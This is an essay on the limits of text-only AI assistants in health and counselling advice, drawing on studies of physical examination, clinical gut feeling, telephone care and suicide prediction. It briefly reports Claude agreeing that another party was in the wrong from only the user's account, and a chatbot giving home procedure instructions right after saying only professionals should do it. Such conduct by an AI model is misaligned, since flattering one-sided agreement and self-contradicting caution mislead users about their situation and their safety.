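# What a text-only assistant cannot know and how it should act on that

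## What reaches a chat assistant and what does not

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on large language models, which produce text in response to text. People increasingly bring them questions they would once have taken to a doctor, counsellor, lawyer or financial adviser. These professionals use what a client tells them, but they also observe and examine the client, check documents, talk to colleagues and often see the same person again. A text-only assistant is a chat model that has only typed words to go on in a given conversation, even if the product can accept other inputs.

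Suppose a parent writes that their two-year-old has had a fever for two days and is "a bit sleepy", and asks what to do. The message gives the assistant an age, a symptom, a duration and one vague description. The assistant also has a great deal of general medical knowledge and can write back.

A doctor in the room starts from the same sentence but learns much more in the first half-minute, mostly by looking. The doctor sees whether the child sits up on the parent's lap or lies limp against a shoulder, what colour the skin is, how hard the child is breathing, and whether the eyes follow a moving hand. The doctor can then take the child's temperature, listen with a stethoscope, and check the ears and the skin under the clothes. The doctor also has the child's medical record, a colleague next door, and the option of seeing the child again later that day. The parent's word "sleepy" hardly matters,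 because the doctor can try to wake the child.

A parent might call a toddler "a bit sleepy" when the child had a bad night, naps late and wakes up wanting juice. A parent who is exhausted or doesn't like to make a fuss might say the same of a toddler they can barely rouse. The assistant can't tell from the message which child the parent means, and advice that suits one would be bad for the other.

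Monica Agrawal, a computer scientist at Duke University, leads a team that collected 11,000 real health conversations between people and chatbots. Spivey's *The hidden risks of asking AI for health advice* reports that she worries about answers in them that are technically correct but medically inappropriate because the context is missing. For example, a paragraph on fever could be accurate for most two-year-olds but badly wrong for the one the user is asking about. This problem is different from the better-known one of chatbots making things up.

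### Four kinds of missing fact

It helps to sort what the assistant lacks by who could supply it.

An *undisclosed fact* is something the user knows and could say but hasn't, perhaps because it didn't seem relevant. The parent knows whether the child has drunk anything since breakfast, and whether she woke when spoken to or had to be shaken. The assistant should usually ask, which takes one message.

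A *checkable fact* is something the user does not know yet but could measure, look up or photograph. "Fever" in the parent's message may mean that the child's forehead feels hot, and a thermometer would give the actual temperature. Here too, the assistant should usually ask, and it may need to explain how to take the measurement, but the result has to be worth the delay. If the child is hard to wake, the parent should not spend time searching the attic for a thermometer.

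An *examination-only fact* is one that only a trained person or an instrument on the spot can establish, such as what the child's chest sounds like through a stethoscope. The parent cannot supply it. If asked, they may guess, and the assistant cannot tell a typed guess from a typed finding. The assistant should usually defer, meaning pass the decision to someone who can examine the child, but only if the fact could change what the parent should do. Without that condition, the assistant would send almost every feverish toddler to a clinic just because no one had listened to their chest, and it would not be useful.

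An *institutional fact* is something a professional gets from records, identity checks, colleagues, local services or follow-up. The child's vaccination history is one if the parent doesn't remember it and the surgery holds the record. The assistant should usually defer here too, but often only for part of the job. For example, the surgery can confirm the vaccinations while the assistant deals with the rest. Follow-up is harder, because a doctor can arrange to see how the child is tomorrow and the assistant generally can't. The assistant can instead offer safety-netting, which means telling someone which changes should make them seek help, how soon and where.

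The same fact can belong to different categories in different households. Blood oxygen is examination-only for most parents but checkable for a parent who owns a pulse oximeter, a small clip that reads it through a fingertip. Some facts outside medicine fit these categories badly. When someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a partner, the most important missing fact may be the partner's version of events. The user may not know it and no instrument can measure it, but a counsellor who sees the couple together can get it by letting both of them talk. This puts it somewhere between examination-only and institutional, and its absence does harm. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study of conversations with the company's own assistant, reports cases in which Claude agreed outright that the other party was in the wrong when it had only the user's account.

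Asking a question also won't always bring out an undisclosed fact. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of US adults. Among those who use chatbots for health, 29% said they would be extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with one, and 26% said they would be not too or not at all comfortable. Some of the second group will not answer the question, or will answer only part of it.

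### Answer, ask, defer, abstain

The words for what an assistant does next are ordinary ones, and people use them loosely, so it is worth fixing them.

To *answer* is to give advice the user can act on without further information, even if the advice comes with a warning. Spivey describes a user who asked a chatbot how to perform a medical procedure at home. The chatbot correctly replied that only professionals should do it, then gave step-by-step instructions. This reply should be counted as an answer, not as caution.

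To *ask* is to request a fact before giving advice. If a full set of instructions comes first and "has she been drinking?" comes last, the parent may well follow the instructions and close the chat without answering. Adam Rodman, an internist and AI researcher in Boston, suggests in Harvard Health's *AI in healthcare* that patients tell the chatbot to interview them as a doctor would, rather than type in a list of symptoms. One advantage is that the chatbot will then ask about symptoms the person does not have, which people rarely volunteer and which are half of the information needed in the fever example.

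To *defer* is to pass the decision to a person who can get the missing information. For the parent, this might mean phoning a nurse line or taking the child to be seen now. Rodman would defer all questions about whether to take a drug or follow a treatment plan, arguing that they depend on physical examination, medical history and clinical judgment. But deferring only works if the user can reach such a person. Anthropic's researchers found people who said they used AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. In polling by KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, 19% of those who used AI for health information gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% gave the lack of a regular provider.

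To *abstain* is to withhold an answer, and the term leaves open whether the assistant should then ask or defer. Sometimes abstaining is enough. Anthropic reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview declined to estimate a user's intelligence from a piece of writing because it had too little information to judge. Declining did no harm in that case. For the parent of a feverish child, abstaining is probably the worst of the four options, since it leaves them with no advice, no question to think about and nowhere to go for help.

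An assistant can do several of these things in a single reply, for different parts of a problem. For example, it could answer the parent's question about fluids and defer on whether the child needs antibiotics. So it makes more sense to ask what an assistant did about a particular decision than to label the whole reply.

### What one finding can do to a probability

A missing fact matters to the extent that learning it would change the decision. For medical findings, there is a standard way to work this out, which starts with the probability that a condition is present before anyone knows the finding. Suppose 1 in 100 two-year-olds who fit the parent's description has a serious bacterial infection. All the numbers in this example are invented to keep the sums easy. One child has the infection for every 99 who don't, so the odds are 1 to 99.

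Now suppose the parent adds that the child is hard to wake. The *likelihood ratio* of a finding is the number by which it multiplies the odds that a condition is present. It comes from comparing how common the finding is in the two groups:

likelihood ratio = (share of children with the condition who show the finding) ÷ (share of children without the condition who show it)

If 40% of the seriously ill children are hard to wake and 5% of the others are, the ratio is 40 ÷ 5 = 8. The odds of serious illness therefore rise from 1:99 to 8:99, which is a probability of 8 ÷ (8 + 99), or about 7.5%.

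One short sentence from the parent raised the estimated risk of a serious infection from 1% to 7.5%. The child is still much more likely than not to be free of one, but staying at home is a very different decision at 7.5% than at 1%. "Probably fine" is true at both risks, so it is a poor guide to what to do.

If the parent says instead that the child wakes easily, the probability of serious illness falls to roughly 0.6%, because 60% of seriously ill children wake easily compared with 95% of the others, a ratio of about 0.63. A finding with a ratio of 1 is equally common in both groups, so it doesn't change the probability and there is no diagnostic reason to ask about it.

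If the parent hasn't mentioned waking at all, the probability stays near 1%. This is an average over the about 5 in 100 children who are hard to wake, for whom it is 7.5%, and the about 95 in 100 who are not, for whom it is 0.6%. An assistant that reads silence as "no" puts this child in the larger group. Silence is some evidence for that, because a parent who had struggled to wake a child might well have mentioned it, but in this example it is too weak to justify going all the way down to 0.6%.

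Repeating the multiplication for further findings is valid only if the findings are independent of each other, both among children with the condition and among children without it. A very drowsy child will also drink less, so multiplying in both "drowsy" and "not drinking" as though they were independent counts part of the same evidence twice.

An assistant is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, of the children it gives a 7.5% chance of serious infection, about 7.5 in every 100 have one. Calibration alone doesn't make an assistant useful. If 1% of feverish children have a serious infection, an assistant that gave every feverish child a 1% chance would be perfectly calibrated but would never pick out the sick ones. *Calibrated deferral* applies the same idea to actions, and means deferring exactly when the actual risk of answering justifies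 the burden of sending the person elsewhere.

### How many people bring such questions

In February 2026, 49% of US adults used chatbots, up from a third in 2024. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 20% of adults used them for medical advice and 10% for emotional support or advice. When Kikuchi and colleagues asked about eight specific health purposes in a June survey, 34% of adults reported using chatbots for at least one. The gap between 20% and 34% is probably due more to the wording than to four months of growth, since the longer list included purposes such as understanding lab results, which not everybody would call medical advice. A quarter of adults used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% used them to help decide whether to see a doctor, which is roughly the case of the feverish child.

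Use is still growing. KFF found that 29% of US adults used AI for health information at least monthly in May 2026, up from 17% two years earlier. An earlier KFF poll (2026) found that 16% had used it for mental health information or advice in the past year. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users worldwide sends a prompt about healthcare each week. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on 3.4 million conversations from a panel of US volunteers. Health is the main subject of one in ten of their ChatGPT conversations over the whole day, and of about one in eight around five and six in the morning, when most doctors' offices are closed.

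The figures for law and money are smaller and cover narrower groups. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports on a UK survey from the winter of 2025–26. Of the 1,428 respondents who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* puts the figure at 18% among US adults who had looked for financial guidance in the past year. Three-quarters of US adults had looked for some, so that is roughly one adult in seven.

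Most of these people also consult other people or sources. Only 6% of the chatbot users in the JUSTICE survey relied on the chatbot alone. But Gallup found that 14% of recent users of AI for health had skipped a visit to a provider in the past 30 days because of what the AI told them. At that visit, the provider could have noticed what their messages to the AI had left out.

Many products now accept photographs, speech and linked records as well as typing. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI began letting US users connect their medical records and Apple Health data (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). Typed questions are still common because connecting records is optional, many people are uneasy about sharing them, and a parent holding a feverish child is quite likely to type only one line.

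## What doctors learn by seeing and examining a patient

A doctor can sometimes see that a diagnosis is wrong before the patient has said anything useful. McGee (2012), in *The Evidence-Based Physical Examination as a Patient Safety Practice*, describes a 47-year-old man who was in hospital for the third time in six weeks with swollen legs and a swollen abdomen. His doctors blamed end-stage cirrhosis of the liver. The doctor on duty walked up to the stretcher and noticed the soft tissue under the man's right ear flicking inward twice with every heartbeat. This movement of his neck veins meant that scar tissue had encased his heart, a condition surgeons can treat. The man could have described his swelling to a text-only assistant in detail, but he probably wouldn't have mentioned his neck veins, because people don't know how those veins are moving.

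### Signs that change the odds

*The Value of the Physical Examination in Modern Medicine*, a textbook chapter (Verghese and McGee, 2025), lists dozens of things a doctor can pick up without asking. Short, shuffling steps and arms that don't swing suggest Parkinson's disease. A foot that swings out in a half-circle at each step suggests an old stroke. Fruity-smelling breath points to a dangerous complication of diabetes. Blue lips can mean too little oxygen, and marked pallor can mean anaemia. Doctors also notice how alert the patient is. In a child with a cough, they look for recession, where the skin sucks in between or below the ribs because breathing has become hard work. They can feel hernias, full bladders and lumps. Some diseases, including Parkinson's, can't be diagnosed by a blood test or scan, so the diagnosis depends on what the doctor finds.

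Researchers have measured the diagnostic value of many of these findings as likelihood ratios. For example, across the studies Verghese and McGee draw on, a median of 22% of patients with a cough and a fever have pneumonia. The doctor checks for five things: a temperature above 37.8°C, a heart rate above 100, crackles in the lungs, faint breath sounds, and no asthma. According to McGee, having four or five of these multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 8.2, and having none or one multiplies them by 0.3. Starting from 22%, four or five findings raise the probability to about 70%, and none or one lowers it to about 8%.

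A patient at home could report three of the five items, because they can take their temperature, count their pulse and say whether they have asthma. The other two, the chest sounds, require an examination. A person who reports a fever, a fast pulse and no asthma has three points, but their total could be three, four or five depending on the chest sounds. A person who scores on none of the three could total anywhere from zero to two. So nothing the person types can place them with certainty in either the high-scoring or the low-scoring group.

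A text-only assistant has even less access to eye movements in a dizzy patient. Sudden, severe dizziness usually comes from a harmless inner ear disorder, but occasionally from a stroke. The doctor looks for eyes that follow a moving target in jerks, for flickering that changes direction, and for a normal response when the doctor turns the patient's head quickly while the patient stares at a fixed point. A normal response is worrying because a faulty inner ear makes the eyes slip off the target and jump back. If they hold steady during the dizziness, the trouble may be in the brain. By McGee's figures, finding any one of these signs multiplies the odds of stroke by 17.2, and finding none multiplies them by 0.01. A hypothetical starting risk of 10% would become 66% or 0.1%. The evidence comes from only 185 patients in two studies, but in those patients the signs ruled out stroke more accurately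 than the first MRI scan.

The table gives likelihood ratios for these and a few other signs.

| Question | What the doctor checks | Result that raises the odds | Result that lowers the odds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, in someone with cough and fever | The five signs together | Four or five: 8.2 | None or one: 0.3 | McGee |
| Pneumonia, in someone with cough and fever | Crackles alone | Present: 2.8 | Absent: 0.8 | Verghese and McGee |
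| Stroke, in someone with acute dizziness | Three eye-movement signs | Any: 17.2 | None: 0.01 | McGee |
| Raised pressure in the left heart, in someone with chest pain and breathlessness | Neck veins, while pressing on the abdomen | Abnormal: 8.0 | Normal: 0.3 | Verghese and McGee |
| Raised pressure in the left heart, in someone with chest pain and breathlessness | Heart rate | Above 100: 5.5 | No useful change | Verghese and McGee |
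| Fluid in the abdomen, in someone with a swollen abdomen | Tapping one side and feeling for a wave on the other | Wave: 5.0 | No wave: 0.5 | Verghese and McGee |

Some signs are less reliable. Doctors can't reliably judge pressure in the heart from crackles, and they often disagree about what they see. Studies of whether doctors agree that neck veins are raised report scores from 0.08 to 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An assistant should therefore be careful with second-hand findings too. If a user says that a doctor heard no crackles last week, that is weak evidence against pneumonia, because even on the day of the examination the absence of crackles only lowers the probability from 22% to about 18%.

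### Gut feeling about a sick child

A doctor sometimes feels that something is wrong with a child without being able to name a sign that explains the feeling. *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) examines whether that feeling is useful for diagnosis.

The study covered 3,890 children who saw a general practitioner (GP) or community paediatrician in Flanders with an illness of at most five days. At the end of each consultation, before any test results came back, the doctor recorded whether the illness looked serious given the history, observation and examination (the clinical impression), and whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they didn't know why. Twenty-one of the children went into hospital with a serious infection, most often pneumonia.

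The most useful group here is the 3,369 children whom the doctors judged not seriously ill. Six of them later went into hospital with a serious infection. The doctor had a gut feeling about two of those six, and about 44 of the other 3,363. That gives the likelihood ratio:

(2 ÷ 6) ÷ (44 ÷ 3,363) ≈ 25.5

Before taking the feeling into account, the risk of serious illness for a child in this group is 6 in 3,369, or about 0.18%. Multiplying the odds of 6 to 3,363 by the likelihood ratio of 25.5 gives 153 to 3,363, a probability of about 4.3%. Counting directly gives the same answer: the doctors had the feeling about 46 children, and two of them were seriously ill. Acting on it every time would have caught two of the six seriously ill children and missed the other four, with 44 false alarms. That seems acceptable if a false alarm means a second opinion and a missed case means sepsis.

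The estimate is very uncertain because it depends entirely on two children. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 7.9 to 82, so the risk after a gut feeling could be anywhere from about 1.4% to 13%.

Doctors were more likely to have the gut feeling when a child had convulsions, weight loss, fast breathing or reduced consciousness, or didn't laugh. To the researchers' surprise, temperature made no difference. One of the strongest triggers was a parent's concern that this illness was unlike any the child had had before, which multiplied the odds of a gut feeling by about 36. This matters for a text-only assistant because a parent can type that concern, and the assistant could ask about it. But the 36 measures how much parents' worry affects doctors, not the child's odds of a serious infection. When other researchers directly measured how parents' worry relates to serious infection, they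 got a far smaller number.

### Why later studies found less

Gut feeling was a much worse predictor in England. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018) reports on 8,394 children who came to general practices with a cough and respiratory infection. Clinicians felt that something was wrong with 20% of them. Of these children, 1.8% went into hospital within 30 days, compared with 0.7% of the rest. Their odds of admission were 2.47 times those of the other children, but after the researchers adjusted for other facts about the child, this ratio fell to 1.11, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

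The two studies were partly measuring different things. The Belgian study counted doctors' unease only about children they had just judged not seriously ill, and they felt it about only 1.4% of those children. In England, a clinician could hear crackles, conclude that the child was ill, and tick the box. The outcomes differed too, because most of the English admissions were for illnesses such as bronchiolitis, viral wheeze and croup. I doubt these differences explain everything.

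Turnbull and colleagues also found no clear link with admission when they looked only at children whose clinician had the feeling despite a low severity score, which is close to the Belgian definition. The odds ratio was 1.26, with an interval from 0.38 to 4.13.

The researchers adjusted for wheeze, recession and temperature, along with age, asthma, vomiting and how long the child had been ill. The adjusted figure of 1.11 therefore measures what a gut feeling adds for someone who already knows all this, as the clinician in the room does. A text-only assistant may know the child's age and whether she has vomited, but it doesn't know whether her skin is sucking in between her ribs. It lacks both the gut feeling and the signs behind it, so the unadjusted 2.47 is probably closer to the size of its loss than 1.11 is.

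A Spanish study of adults fits this reading. Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, had 155 GPs record their gut feelings about 1,487 patients. A sense of alarm had a likelihood ratio of 2.8 for cancer or another serious disease found within two months. When the researchers adjusted for age, sex, the type and length of the visit, and symptoms associated with cancer, the odds ratio fell only from 5.6 to 5.3. A patient could type most of these facts. The patients and diseases differed from those in England, so the comparison is loose. Still, one would expect this pattern if gut feeling is largely a quick summary of what the doctor sees and hears.

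What a likelihood ratio means for a patient also depends on how common serious infection is in that setting. Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019), in *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, studied 162 feverish children in a hospital emergency department in Riga, after staff had sent the least urgent cases elsewhere. Of these children, 28% had serious bacterial infections. Gut feeling had a likelihood ratio of only 3.1, but that raised the probability from 28% to 55%. In the Belgian group, the same ratio would have raised the risk from 0.18% to about 0.6%.

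The doctors in Riga also recorded when they felt reassured, and their reassurance was more informative than their alarm. They felt reassured about 44 of the 115 children without a serious infection and only 2 of the 46 with one, a likelihood ratio of 8.8 in favour of no serious infection. Around 4% of the children they felt reassured about had a serious infection. Most feverish children are fine, and looking at one usually gives the doctor a good reason to stop worrying. A text-only assistant lacks that reason, so it has to send more healthy children to be seen or accept more risk of missing a serious infection.

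Parental concern was a weak predictor of serious infection in Riga. Of the parents whose child had a serious infection, 83% thought the illness was different from earlier ones, but so did 59% of the other parents, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.4. Most parents who take a child to a hospital emergency department are already worried, so worry doesn't distinguish the seriously ill children very well. None of the behaviours parents reported, such as drowsiness or inconsolable crying, was significantly associated with infection, although a study with 46 infections could easily miss a moderate association. *The Role of Parental Concerns in the Recognition of Sepsis in Children*, a literature review, found only one study with original data on how accurate parents' assessments were, and it used data from the same Belgian children. If a parent types "she's never been like this before", an assistant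 should be more cautious, but nobody knows by how much.

### When nobody looks

The harm from a missing examination is hard to count. In *Inadequacies of Physical Examination as a Cause of Medical Errors*, Verghese, Charlton and colleagues (2015) point out that such oversights are hard to study from patients' charts, because a chart may record a full examination that never took place. They instead asked doctors for stories of these oversights and collected 208.

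In 63% of the cases in Stanford Medicine 25's *Medical Errors and Adverse Events from a Missed or Inadequate Physical Exam* (2016), nobody had done the relevant examination. In another 14%, the doctor found the sign but misread it. These failures led to a missed or delayed diagnosis in 76% of cases and late or absent treatment in 42%. Doctors missed several pregnancies, many strangulated hernias, a gunshot entrance wound, and shingles in a patient with chest pain who went on to have an X-ray of the heart's arteries. When nobody did the examination, the doctor lacked the same physical findings that a text-only assistant lacks, despite being in the same building as the patient.

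The 208 cases cannot show how often skipping an examination causes harm. Stanford Health Care's *The Importance of the Physical Exam* explains that they came from a survey that asked 5,000 physicians for first-hand stories. Nobody knows how many examinations those physicians had skipped without harm, or how many harmful omissions they never discovered, forgot or preferred not to mention. Dramatic cases are also easier to remember. The percentages, including the 63%, describe the stories doctors told and do not measure the risk of skipping an examination. Other evidence also suggests that poor examinations lead to errors, but it is not conclusive. *Diagnostic Errors and the Bedside Clinical Examination* (Clark, Derakhshan and Desai, 2018) reports that systematic reviews attribute a large share of diagnostic errors, perhaps most of them, to poor history-taking and examination, but that few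 studies come from real clinical settings.

Telephone consultations are the closest thing in ordinary medicine to a text-only assistant. *Patient safety in remote primary care encounters* (Payne, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) analysed 95 safety incidents from remote care in the UK, almost all involving phone calls. Most came from complaints and closed legal claims, and the researchers altered details to protect the patients. In one case, a doctor spoke to the older sister of a 16-year-old girl with fever, shaking and lethargy, and advised rest for probable glandular fever. The girl died of sepsis. An elderly woman was given laxatives after a phone consultation, but she had a bowel obstruction from a trapped hernia and died in the operating theatre. The parents of a baby who turned a funny colour when feeding sent photographs, but the clinician could not easily see the blueness against the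 baby's dark skin. The baby had a serious heart defect.

The researchers think an in-person examination would probably have readily revealed most of these conditions. They also list subtler things the clinicians could not see, such as walking speed, agitation, eye contact and signs of self-harm. Some calls also went wrong because they were too short or the clinician hardly asked anything. When a man with lung disease and worsening breathlessness rang his surgery, the staff asked him whether it was an emergency. He said no, so they booked him in for two weeks later, and he died before the appointment. The staff had asked him to make the judgement he was phoning them for. A chat assistant could easily make the same mistake.

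Even so, Payne and colleagues found fewer than 100 cases of death or serious harm after an extensive search going back several years. That is very few, given that a third of GP consultations in England in 2024 were by telephone, according to *Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations* (Edwards, Caddick and colleagues, 2026). One likely reason is that most callers are not seriously ill. Another is that staff often noticed trouble and changed course, as the researchers saw while following 12 practices. One GP switched to video even though a father sounded unconcerned about his child, and saw that the child was struggling to breathe. A man who only wanted painkillers for his sinuses turned out to be having a heart attack, after a trainee insisted on seeing him because he sounded unwell and his story didn't quite make sense. Out-of-hours services also had their own rules, such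 as never assessing abdominal pain remotely and seeing any child whose parent rings back.

A text-only assistant can adopt some of those rules, but it can't hear that a patient sounds unwell or call them into the surgery. The small number of incidents is therefore weak evidence that advice based on typed words alone would be as safe. That number is also a minimum, because a case entered the sample only if someone noticed the harm, connected it to the call and reported it.

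### How far the history alone can go

Medical teachers often say that 80% of diagnoses come from the history alone, meaning what the patient tells the doctor. If so, a text-only assistant may not be missing much.

The saying has evidence behind it. *A History of Patient History-Taking* (Zander, 2022) traced it back to Robert Platt, a British physician who in 1947 wrote down a diagnosis for 100 of his patients after taking the history and again after examination and tests. The first diagnosis was right or substantially right in 74. In later studies the share ranged from 56%, in a series of 630 patients, to 88%, in an eye clinic in Los Angeles. *A study on relative contributions of the history, physical examination and investigations* (Roshan and Rao, 2000) found 77 of 98 patients. The average across the six studies Zander found is about 76%.

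But in these studies a doctor took the history, usually with the patient in the room. Zander notes that such a history includes the patient's tone, general appearance and all that goes unsaid. The doctor also chose the questions, whereas a chat usually starts with whatever the user thought worth mentioning.

The best-known of the studies shows further limits. Hampton, Harrison and colleagues (1975), in *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis*, had hospital physicians record a diagnosis at each stage for 80 outpatients. The physicians had the final diagnosis in 66 cases after taking the history. However, they had also read a letter from the patient's GP, who could have already examined the patient, and in 37 cases the final diagnosis matched the GP's. They were worse at predicting the patient's management than the diagnosis,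 getting it right in 60 cases after the history and in 12 more after the examination. The referrals were also non-urgent, and Hampton and colleagues warn against extending the result to emergencies, where physical signs may matter most.

A more basic problem with judging a method by its share of correct diagnoses is that the share can be high even if the method misses every serious illness. A doctor who wrote "not serious" for all 3,890 Belgian children without looking at them would have been right 99.5% of the time and missed all 21 serious infections. Much of an examination's value comes from ruling out dangerous alternatives to a diagnosis that is probably correct. In *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter*, examination and urgent laboratory tests rarely produced the correct hypothesis but did more to eliminate the wrong ones.

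Hampton and colleagues also excluded another 40 patients whose GPs had referred them to the clinic for high blood pressure, because a physical sign had already established the diagnosis. That was reasonable for their purposes, but counting those patients would lower the share of patients diagnosed by their history from 66 in 80 to 66 in 120, or 55%. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so a person who has it may have nothing to report to a text-only assistant.

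## What counsellors notice beyond the words

Someone who is thinking about suicide may choose not to say so, so counsellors also pay attention to how a client talks. Suppose a woman says she has been "a bit low, but managing". Her counsellor may move on if she says it easily, but will probably find a reason to see her alone if she says it after a long silence and her husband, sitting beside her, has been answering half the questions for her. A text-only assistant would receive the same words in both cases.

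*Intervention among Suicidal Men*, an article about telephone crisis lines, explains that non-verbal cues can suggest that a client is currently suicidal, and that crisis workers on the phone get fewer of them. Those workers still hear the caller's voice, which is lost in text. *Digitizing Social Counseling* raises the concern that misunderstandings become more frequent as a result.

The table gives an example of each kind of cue and a decision it can change. A safety plan, agreed with the client, lists warning signs, things that help, and people to contact in a crisis.

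| Cue | What the counsellor might notice | Decision it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of voice | A flat "I'm okay" | Whether to accept the answer |
| Pauses | A long silence before "no" to a question about suicide | Whether to ask again before agreeing a safety plan |
| Agitation | Pacing, wringing hands | How urgently the client needs help |
| Intoxication | Slurred speech, a smell of alcohol | Whether to repeat the assessment later, and whether the client can go home alone |
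| Self-care | Unwashed clothes, obvious weight loss | Whether the client could carry out a safety plan at home |
| Words that don't fit the manner or the facts | A cheerful story that doesn't explain a bruise | Whether to report possible abuse |
| Change since the last session | A talkative client who now barely speaks | How urgent the case is, and whether the old safety plan still holds |
| Another person in the room | A partner who answers for the client | Whether to see the client alone before asking about abuse |

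Counsellors and psychiatrists also hear from other people. Teaching slides from Massachusetts General Hospital's MGH CME programme (2025) list family, friends, roommates, ambulance crews and the patient's other clinicians as sources for a suicide assessment. The slides also note that drunkenness, pain, delirium or a language barrier can explain a remark that seems suicidal, which is one reason to assess the person more than once.

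### Denials shortly before a suicide

Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs (2003), in *Clinical Correlates of Inpatient Suicide*, reviewed the charts of 76 patients who killed themselves in hospital or just after leaving. Of the 50 whose charts recorded what they had last told staff about suicidal thoughts, 39 had denied having any. Yet 60 of the 76 had shown severe anxiety or agitation in their last week.

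One patient's notes for a single day record pacing, hand-wringing, three denials of suicidal thoughts and a promise not to self-harm. The patient also said they were afraid of hurting themselves. Staff were checking on the patient every 15 minutes, and the suicide happened between two checks. A transcript of that day would have included the denials, the promise and the stated fear, but not the pacing or hand-wringing. Twenty-one of the 76 patients had made a promise of this kind, so an assistant shouldn't be much reassured when a user types one.

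These numbers are less informative than they look, because Busch and colleagues had no comparison group. If 78% of the patients who survived also denied suicidal thoughts, a denial would not indicate higher or lower risk. Agitation, which is common on psychiatric wards, would be just as uninformative if survivors showed it equally often. Berman's *Risk factors proximate to suicide and suicide risk assessment* found anxiety or agitation and sleep problems in the charts of most of 157 people who died by suicide, but it also had no survivors for comparison.

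A review of 22 studies, described in Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It*, found that about half of people with suicidal thoughts denied having them, as did about half of those who died by suicide. Some of the people who died were probably honest in their denials, and even a skilled counsellor could not have noticed thoughts they had not yet had. Psychiatric Times (2025) includes devastating news, drinking and sudden impulse among its explanations for why some patients die within 24 hours of a denial. In surveys cited in *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026), 11–17% of people said they had no suicidal thoughts or plan before their attempt.

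For a text-only assistant, it is more useful to know how much it can infer when someone does not mention suicide. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies that recorded whether people had expressed suicidal thoughts and whether they later died by suicide. Outside psychiatric services, 22% of those who died by suicide had expressed such thoughts, compared with about 4% of those who did not die by suicide. The likelihood ratio is therefore 22 ÷ 4 = 5.5 for expressing suicidal thoughts and 78 ÷ 96, or about 0.8, for not expressing them. These ratios are rough because the studies' results varied widely, but they suggest that an assistant should take a mention of suicide seriously and treat the absence of one as almost no evidence either way.

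### How well clinicians predict suicide

Clinicians mostly can't see a suicide coming when the patient denies it, even when they are in the room. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* cites a study that scored clinicians on how often they rated a person who later died by suicide as higher risk than one who didn't. A coin toss would score 0.5, and the clinicians scored 0.55, with a confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.73. They did better on suicide attempts, at 0.73. In a separate meta-analysis, clinicians missed 69% of the people who went on to harm themselves.

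Suicide is hard to predict even with standard risk factors. Teismann and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which researchers combined several factors to identify a high-risk group of psychiatric patients. Over about five years, 5.5% of that group died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the other patients. The factors did identify patients at higher risk, but about 95% of the high-risk group did not die by suicide, and 44% of the patients who did were outside it. In some settings, suicidal thoughts are too common to show which patients are at highest risk. Hayward, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide*, found them in 76.4% of people who came to a psychiatric emergency service.

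The main obstacle is that suicide is rare, especially over the few days a counsellor has to worry about. Teismann and colleagues calculate the effect of this for patients who have just left a psychiatric hospital, about 57 in 100,000 of whom die by suicide in the first week. With the accuracy from the meta-analysis, a method would flag 56% of those who die and 21% of everyone else. Among 100,000 patients, that is 32 people who die and about 21,000 who don't, or roughly 660 false alarms for each correct one.

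That accuracy comes from studies with years of follow-up, and agitation may be a better guide to the next few days than to the next few years, as Busch and colleagues suspect. But it would have to be far better to be useful, because even a sign with a likelihood ratio of 50, about twice the figure for gut feeling in the Belgian children, would give about 35 false alarms for each correct one.

*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a UK inquiry into 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. When the chance of death in a given week is well under 1%, "low immediate risk" accurately describes nearly everybody, including most of the people who will die, though some of those judgements were surely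 careless. Treatment may also have saved some of the patients whom clinicians rightly worried about, which would make the clinicians' predictions look worse than they were.

Being in the room therefore helps counsellors predict suicide less than people often assume, but it does help them see what the client needs now. Teismann and colleagues recommend using the conversation to find out what is driving the crisis and how severe it already is. In its guideline for England, NICE tells clinicians not to use low, medium and high risk categories to decide who gets treatment. A client who hasn't slept for three nights and can't sit still needs help tonight, however likely suicide is. An assistant doesn't have to predict suicide either, but it does have to find out about problems like the lost sleep.

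### Whether people say more in text

Some people tell a machine things they would keep from a person. In an experiment that Peart and colleagues cite, people went through a clinical screening interview with a virtual human. Those who believed the virtual human was fully automated were less afraid of disclosing things, less concerned about the impression they made, and showed sadness more intensely than those who believed a person was involved. A text-only assistant would benefit from this openness but would not see the sadness.

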